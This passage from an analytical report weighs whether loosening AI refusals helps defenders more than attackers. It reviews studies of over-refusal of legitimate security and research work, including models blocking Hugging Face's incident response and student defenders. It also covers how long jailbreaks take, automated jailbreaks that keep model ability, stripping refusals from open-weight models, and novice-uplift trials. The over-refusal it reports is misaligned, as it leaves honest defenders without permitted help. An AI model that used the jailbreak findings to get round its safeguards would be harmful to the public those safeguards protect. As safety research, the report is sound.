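The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained one of eleven security-sensitive words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of prompts that contained none, a ratio of 2.72. The two groups contained different requests, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as semantically equivalent. A student who writes "exploit" is more likely to be asking about an exploit, so the words themselves may not explain the whole difference.

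In a further analysis, Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts would be refused, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning scored 0.827, while one that used only the listed words and any claim of authorisation scored 0.572. The models seem to have refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones, which is harder to fix than a reliance on forbidden words.

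Models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were on the "blue team", the usual name for defenders, or that the task was for a competition, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. If a prompt with such a claim also contained a security-sensitive word, the models refused half the time. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell and colleagues (2026) suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. They add that describing an attack already under way seemed to help a little, but not if the prompt also included security terms or a claim of authorisation.

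When the researchers removed the claim to test whether it caused the refusals, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they describe rewriting the prompts that the models had refused. If they reran only those, the rate could not have risen, and some of the fall may be chance, since a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

If the effect is real, a stated-purpose rule could treat honest professionals even worse than the worked example assumed. That is one argument for checking credentials instead of relying on what people type. But none of the students were attackers, so the study can't show whether a criminal's cover story would have the same effect on the models.

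The reported refusal rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, including warnings that something "could be used for" harm, which a model may add to a good answer. In a check of 200 replies, the search flagged 50% as refusals and human readers flagged 35%.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which Cisco Talos cites, is more recent evidence from professionals using current models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff wanted AI agents to use a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to reconstruct the timeline and work out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched. This meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code to commercial models, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging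 Face said "refused a large part of that work". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines, and this also kept the sensitive data in-house.

Hugging Face says that with AI it did in hours what would usually take days, so the refusals don't seem to have seriously hindered the response. In its disclosure, the company doesn't say how long they delayed it. It also writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was more critical, telling Fortune (2026) that the leading US companies' closed models are dangerous to use for defence during an attack. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

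Hugging Face also had an unusually good alternative, because it had the engineers and hardware to run a large open-weight model at short notice. Its *a* in the formula was therefore high. A hospital or a town council under the same attack might have had nothing to switch to. Loosening restrictions would give such a defender more new answers than it would give Hugging Face.

### Does it matter who seems to be asking?

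Biologists and security staff are refused because of what they ask. Several studies test whether refusals also depend on who is asking, by keeping the request the same and changing the apparent user. In an early one, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each after a short biography of an invented user. The model refused 44% of requests for right-leaning arguments from conservatives and 76% from liberals. For left-leaning arguments, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. It also refused women, younger users and Asian-Americans more often when they asked for dangerous or illegal information.

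These rates are high partly because Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. ChatGPT wrote the five biographies for each identity. On dangerous or illegal topics, two sets written for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates, so some of the demographic gaps may come from the particular biographies used.

A user's education may also affect whether they are refused. Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models withheld information more often from users with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. Such users may also be less able to find the answer elsewhere, in which case they would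 gain more from looser restrictions.

Real users rarely state their race or schooling, so Haq and Saldías tested whether models react differently to a stated identity than to a dialect. They asked two small open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence fragments taken from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and others gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the English of Singapore. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. When prompts used dialect instead of the statement, the gap shrank to 0.6 points.

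Haq and Saldías call the drop in refusals for dialect prompts a "dialect jailbreak", but their counts indicate that leaving out the user's biography accounts for the whole drop. Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to users who said they were Black, 116 to those who wrote in African American Vernacular English, and 95 to those who wrote standard English and said nothing about themselves. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which is understandable when the user has sent only half a sentence. The study shows that Gemma treats people differently according to their stated race, but it is poor evidence about safety filters.

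Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, compared identity with other causes of refusal. They gave 16 open-weight models 15 personas, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and three text-classification tasks with nine versions of the wording. The models had to answer as the persona, so they may have refused to play the part rather than to help a user with that identity. Average refusal rates across the models and the two more sensitive tasks ranged from 4.24% for an able-bodied persona to 14.67% for a Black one.

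The differences between models were far larger. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama2-13B refused 87.36% of the time, Llama3-8B 23.45% and Llama3.2-3B 0.10%. In Google's Gemma family, refusals rose between versions, from 0.19% for Gemma-7B to 13.18% for Gemma2-9B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research had overestimated the effect of personas. An honest user's choice of chatbot probably matters more than anything they say about themselves, at least for the small and older models in these experiments.

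Models also refuse people who ask about their own group. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.61% of all harmless prompts in the same benchmark. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a message that said only that the writer was proud to be Jewish.

### What the benchmarks miss

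All these rates are shares of prompts, so they don't show how refusals are spread across users. Beam's 2.3% could mean that everyone is refused about once in 43 messages, or that one user in 43 is refused every time. Benchmarks also don't record whether a refused user then got the answer some other way, which is the *a* in the formula. To estimate how many people would benefit, a company would have to follow accounts over time and see which ones repeatedly hit the same block.

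Benchmark prompts are also fixed, and each is labelled "harmless" regardless of who might send it. In the cyber-defence competition, a student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, every five seconds. Llama refused, but it answered in full after the researchers changed a few words to remove the mention of a competition. Campbell and colleagues count the refusal as an error because a student defender sent the request. An attacker could send the same text, or keep rewording it until it worked, and the answer would still count as an improvement on a benchmark.

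## Did refusals stop skilled attackers in the first place?

In the worked example, sophisticated adversaries gained far less from looser restrictions if they could already get most of their answers by jailbreaking the restricted model or using another model that doesn't refuse. If both are easy, Cisco Talos is right that refusals mainly hinder defenders.

### How long a jailbreak takes

Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attack AI models in cooperation with the companies that make them. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

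The experts tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. They broke the older model in 10 minutes with a technique that was already public. Breaking the newer one took them over seven hours, and they had to develop their own technique.

The effort a jailbreak takes also depends on the subject. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that carries out these attacks, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that biological misuse took five hours to unlock and other harmful content took 10 minutes. Companies build some of their classifiers for a single subject, which leaves other subjects less protected. Biological misuse may also be easier to prevent because fewer legitimate users need the same answers, so a company can block more without losing much. Hacking is harder to block because defenders and attackers do much of the same work.

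UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its robustness to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

A state intelligence service can easily spare seven hours of an expert's time. In Clymer and colleagues' model, those hours would add less than a day to a project that might take months. Real attackers may need longer, though. Government testers have sometimes had help that criminals lack, including non-public versions of Anthropic's systems and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Companies also ban accounts and fix the jailbreaks they discover, so an attacker may have to start again halfway through.

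Cybersecurity safeguards seem to have improved since 2025. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is hard to compare with the earlier results because hacking tips may be easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as much more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give a figure in expert hours. In one set of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker would still sometimes succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are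 probably not independent, and OpenAI makes the model more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk, so the real figure could be much lower.

Outsiders found some gaps in Anthropic's Fable 5 soon after its release in June. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested both models on 7,826 harmful requests, using hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. The models resisted most attacks. Most successes came from attacks that adapted, while disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, which again favours persistent attackers. 0DIN, a security company that keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found within hours of the launch that eleven of them worked on Fable 5. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* calls eleven a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before testing was complete. 0DIN sells protection against jailbreaks, and a count of working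 techniques doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for it. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's scale, so a jailbreak could still exist at the level below. UK AISI couldn't check the claim before the launch because Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for this model.

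### Jailbroken answers can be worse

A jailbroken model may give worse answers, a loss of quality that researchers call the "jailbreak tax". It is hard to measure with dangerous questions, because checking an answer could mean testing whether a weapon works. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They trained or instructed models to refuse the questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. For a model with its usual safety training, they reworded the problems to sound dangerous, so that "1 + 1" became a question about adding bombs.

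Let B be the share of questions that the unrestricted model gets right, and J the share it gets right when a jailbreak has made it answer. Then

jailbreak tax = (B − J) ÷ B

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost after a jailbreak. If a model normally gets 80% of answers right and gets 60% right after a jailbreak, the tax is 25%. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks and found taxes of up to 92% on mathematics, although some methods barely reduced accuracy. At that point it was reasonable to hope that many jailbreaks gave attackers little of value.

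Newer models have weakened that hope. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. They scored each jailbreak by its best result across ten ways of asking, because a determined attacker would try several and keep the best. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, which would look better if jailbreaks ruined the answers.

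Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required reasoning. Averaged across the models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended most on recall. In a preliminary test on a task where the model had to carry out a series of steps itself, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards by an average of 40%. Jailbreaking may therefore make the model a good deal less useful to an attacker who wants it to run a long operation, but very little less useful to one who wants a fact.

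These averages combine jailbreaks that get past Anthropic's classifiers with many that don't. Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that the classifiers protect. Most almost never got through. Some complicated ones got through 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The exception was an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got through 92–100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%.

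Testers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newer classifiers without finding a complete universal jailbreak. That suggests the system holds up well against people working by hand, but the result from Zhu and colleagues makes it less reassuring about a well-funded group that can automate the search. Their sample of 25 prompts is small, though, and they ran the tests before Anthropic released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards.

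The tax also complicates *a*, the share of requests that already had a comparable answer. Someone who has jailbroken Haiku 4.5 and gets answers a third worse than normal doesn't quite have comparable answers. If Anthropic loosened Haiku's restrictions, this person would get better answers to the same questions but few answers to new ones.

### Using a model that doesn't refuse

Attackers can avoid jailbreaking by downloading an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any classifier that came with it, and the developer can't repair or recall the copy. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Removing refusals can damage the model's other abilities, so an altered copy may answer every request but answer some of them less well. The largest models also need expensive hardware, though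 a well-funded group can rent or buy it.

Some models need little altering to be useful to attackers. When UK AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the testers tried again.

These models are not far behind the best closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two groups on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September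 2025.

Open-weight models' lower price is another attraction. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek didn't get as far. An attacker has little reason to struggle with a closed model's safeguards for tasks that an open-weight model can do.

Tasks that only the best closed models can do are different. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it planned to make open-weight later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that K3 performed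 significantly below the most recent leading models. It did outperform GLM-5.2, and it helped with attacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An attacker could therefore get full cooperation from K3 and still be unable to do what they could with a leading model.

Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A skilled group restricted to K3 has no real substitute for this capability, so the group's *a* for requests that need it depends almost entirely on whether the group can jailbreak Astra or a similar model.

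UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before AI hacking abilities become cheap and widely available, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses. A company that unblocks a hacking task as soon as its model masters it could give skilled attackers something new, but it gives them much less if it waits until open-weight models can do the same task.

### The Fable 5 dispute

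In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over whether a jailbreak had given attackers anything new. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak soon after Fable 5's release on June 9, and it exposed several software vulnerabilities and produced one exploit. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is also said to have discussed the matter with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

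Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Anthropic's officials told the government that the jailbreak was fairly simple, that other models could produce the same results and that it didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* includes a different account by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly after he refused.

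On June 12 the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the American defenders who were using them.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had found the vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. According to The Executive Brief, the news site Semafor cited unnamed sources who said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion was unclear. Even if it was correct, the group may have got nothing from Fable 5 that it couldn't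 have got elsewhere.

In Anthropic's comparison, weaker models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Eight weaker models reproduced the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in Zhu and colleagues' study. If the comparison is right, *a* was close to 100% for what Amazon's researchers obtained, and an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the jailbreak.

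Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, because its best public model was off the market. It was also considering a stock market listing, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Moussouris's view supports the company's, but Anthropic chose to show her the report. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found. Someone who used the same technique on more difficult software might have found flaws that Haiku 4.5 would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set its strongest models apart, but a handful of examples can't show that this holds for every target.

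Anthropic still trained the new classifier, which blocks the technique over 99% of the time. The company says what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, but doesn't say how many additional harmless coding requests the classifier flags. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

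This was a poor trade by Anthropic's own findings. The new classifier blocks work that many weaker models can do, so it should barely slow a skilled attacker, while honest programmers get more refusals. Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that reproduced the exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but the fallback suggests that Anthropic wasn't worried about users getting this kind of help from a weaker model.

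The same reasoning makes the block a good candidate for loosening, since removing it would help programmers and give attackers very little. In September Anthropic loosened some restrictions with Fable 5.1, which lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its classifiers also wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, although Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

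### Grading what a jailbreak adds

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. A few days after the launch, Anthropic had already rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. After the government lifted its order, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

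The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different attacks does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find the technique?

They add up the scores to get a level, which they can then raise but not lower. For instance, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

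Capability gain, which measures what a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, matters most for working out what loosening would give skilled attackers. A jailbreak gets the top score if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse would have severe consequences. If it scores zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The Log4Shell jailbreak in Anthropic's example would therefore be CJS-0 today, even if the technique were public and worked on the first try.

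A company could use the same test before it loosens a rule. It would take a sample of the requests it plans to allow, give them to the tools attackers already have, and compare the answers with its own model's. It would have to repeat the test for each new model, since a better model might find things in the same code that the old one couldn't.

The scale is less suited to showing who benefits from a jailbreak. A technique scores low for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work, and low for ease of use if it needs skilled prompting and many attempts. Those are good reasons to expect it to spread slowly. But a state agency might still be able to find and use it, so a jailbreak that only the most dangerous users can exploit may get a lower rating than one that helps everyone a little.

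Anthropic also stands to benefit from how the scale works. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak added little or no capability, which would place the finding at or near the bottom of the scale. If the government had accepted such a scale in early June, Anthropic would have had a strong case against the order that shut down its models. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still the right way to measure what an attacker gains, but Anthropic's stake in the result is a reason to have someone other than the developer make the comparison.

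### How safeguards and substitutes combine

Loosening restrictions gives a skilled attacker a new answer only if no other model could supply it and no jailbreak had worked. The table uses invented figures to show how many new answers a group of such attackers would gain if the company allowed 1,000 of their requests that it had previously blocked.

| Requests another model answers equally well | Jailbreaks work on 80% of the rest | Jailbreaks work on 5% of the rest |
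|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 95 |
| 20% | 160 | 760 |

If other models can answer 90% of the requests and jailbreaks usually work on the rest, attackers gain only 20 answers, because the old restrictions were hardly stopping them. If other models can answer only 20% and jailbreaks rarely work, attackers gain 760. When a company relaxes a safeguard, skilled attackers gain more if the safeguard was hard to jailbreak and the model was well ahead of its rivals.

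Talos's argument is therefore strongest for routine work such as finding simple vulnerabilities, where attackers have many other models to choose from. It is much weaker for the most advanced hacking tasks on models such as Astra and Mythos 5.1. The makers of these models have spent heavily on keeping attackers out, and open-weight models can't yet do the same work. A group that can automate its jailbreaks may already be getting through, and would then gain less from looser rules than the table's highest figure. But a company deciding whether to loosen a rule can't count on that, because it would be assuming its own safeguards had failed.

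## How much can unskilled people gain?

Low-skill adversaries may gain more from looser restrictions than any other malicious group. They have fewer ways around a refusal than skilled adversaries, since few of them could develop a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours. They also know less to begin with, so a good answer could help them more. But they may also be the group least able to use an answer, since someone can read clear instructions for growing cells and still kill the cells.

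Researchers recruit ordinary people with little relevant experience to stand in for would-be terrorists and extortionists, whom they can't recruit. They give some of the participants AI models and compare how the two groups do. This measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have.

Trials with these volunteers could overstate or understate what adversaries can do. The volunteers earn an hourly wage, have permission to do the work and don't need to hide it. In the laboratory trial described below, they also got a fully equipped lab, which a terrorist would have to build or get into. But they stop when the trial ends, while someone set on an attack might keep going for years. The trials also can't measure how many unskilled people want to do harm.

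Loosening restrictions is also a smaller change than the one these trials measure. The trials compare using a model with using the internet, whereas loosening moves people from a restricted model to a less restricted one. Novices therefore gain only the part of the uplift that the restrictions were preventing.

### Answering questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people for their trial. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using AI for some tasks and not for others. The other 47 could program and had a background in science or engineering. Most of them did one coding task, either with AI or without. The problems came from eight test sets on subjects such as fixing failed experiments, with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours. People with AI could use several models,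 including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The models helped novices on seven of the eight tests. On a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts who had the web but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The comparison favors the novices, though, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices often had 90.

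On the remaining set, a long virology design problem, people scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, which is no real difference. Both groups had received the scientific paper that describes the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this spared participants the search for the right source, so they only had to read it. If so, much of the models' help to novices was in finding and sorting information, and anyone who already had the right paper gained little.

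### Did safeguards get in the way?

Since 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, loosening them might give novices little extra help. In the worked example, low-skill adversaries gained 6,300 new answers because only 30% of their blocked requests already had an answer. If 90% of those requests already had one, the adversaries would gain 900 new answers.

The 89.6% figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from notes participants wrote after each task about where they got stuck and what frustrated them, which an AI model then labelled. Nobody asked them directly about safeguards, so someone who met a refusal and switched to another model might not have mentioned it. The labels also look unreliable, since "LLM refusal" appears for 22.1% of the people in the control group, who had no model to use. Some participants had experience testing models or writing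 prompts, which most novices lack.

Several of the test sets also cover ordinary laboratory methods, which AI companies may never have meant to block. The long virology problem was more sensitive, and two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts when the researchers tested them directly on it. A participant who was refused could switch to a model that answered. In that situation, it makes little difference whether one company keeps or drops its refusals.

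Zhang and colleagues also argue that because a refusal is easy to recognise as a safety measure, it may prompt determined users to look for another route. A plausible but wrong answer might deter them more, because they would waste time on it. The trial didn't compare the two approaches, and wrong answers would also mislead honest students who asked the same question, with no warning to look elsewhere.

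### Doing the work in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether novices could carry out the physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them AI models plus the internet and the other 76 the internet alone. Participants worked on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with a goal for each task but no instructions or human guidance. Together the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers used low-risk materials.

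The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), and so did five without (6.6%). The nonprofit that ran the trial gives the rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
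|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But among people who attended nearly every session, significantly more of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (80% against 63%). The AI group also got further into the tasks, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

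So few people finished the core tasks that one or two more could have reversed the result. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the plausible range runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

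The models in this trial had their safety classifiers switched off, so the measured uplift is close to the most that novices could have gained in the lab if companies had switched those classifiers off for everyone in mid-2025. The gain could have been larger only if the restricted models had left novices worse off than having no model. The best estimate is that novices with the models succeeded at a typical task about 1.4 times as often as those without. The models may still have been trained to refuse some requests, so a model with no restrictions might have helped novices more.

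Experts and experienced forecasters had expected AI to raise success on the core tasks from 12% to 27%, so the result surprised many of them. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Even a large gain in lab skill might not raise the danger by as much, since an attacker also needs materials, a place to work and a reason to do it.

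### Why the two results differ

The two trials used many of the same models, so their different results probably have more to do with the tasks than the models. A correct answer on a test shows that someone has access to information, but growing cells also takes practical skills, such as keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Active Site compares having the information to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't make someone a good driver. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes.

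Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices used the models badly. They may not have known which follow-up questions to ask or when an answer was wrong, and 40% never uploaded an image that a model could have checked. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

Some of the trouble came from the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and lab notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND. They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, a step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only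 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people completed the task.

This makes the physical step look easier, because the success rate rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29) when only the people who chose correctly are counted. Those people may have been more capable to begin with, so the others might not have done as well with better advice. Still, bad information seems to explain part of what had looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger uplift.

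Newer models still have weaknesses that matter in a lab. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five of them the records from 20 real research decisions and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which professional scientists also found AI less useful at the bench than elsewhere in their work.

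Skilled wrongdoers might gain more in the lab than unskilled ones if models work better for people who can guide them. The laboratory trial couldn't test this because all its participants were novices. One of the trial's co-authors argues in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that researchers should start designing trials with experts now. These trials will be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

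### Hacking

Unskilled people may gain more from AI in hacking than in laboratory work. A model can't do physical lab work for a novice, but it can run commands on a computer, so it can do some of the hacking itself as well as provide information.

The first large trial found only weak evidence that AI helps the least skilled people most. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which UK AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technically trained people who finished by 5, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks,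 with or without AI. AI helped novices most with the first few questions, and that help may have given them the basic skills or the motivation to carry on.

Safeguards were more of a nuisance here than in Zhang and colleagues' trial. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages. Looser restrictions would have saved them time, but most people would probably still have been unable to carry out the harder attacks.

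A hacking competition called NeuroGrid shows a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have been better prepared in other ways.

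In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the RAND trial to newer, improved models through Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs themselves. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. People in the original trial had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges, even with help from chatbots.

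The researchers ran the tool themselves in the retest, so it didn't test novices. The simulated targets also had no defenders watching for an intruder. But the retest suggests that a novice's own skill matters much less once an agent does the work.

Loosening restrictions would add little for attacks of this difficulty, because anyone could already buy access to the models that solved them or download a roughly comparable open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. Novices have more to gain from looser restrictions on the strongest models, such as Astra, because they have no other way to get that level of ability and may not need much skill to use a model that can work without step-by-step guidance.

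### Better models behind stricter safeguards

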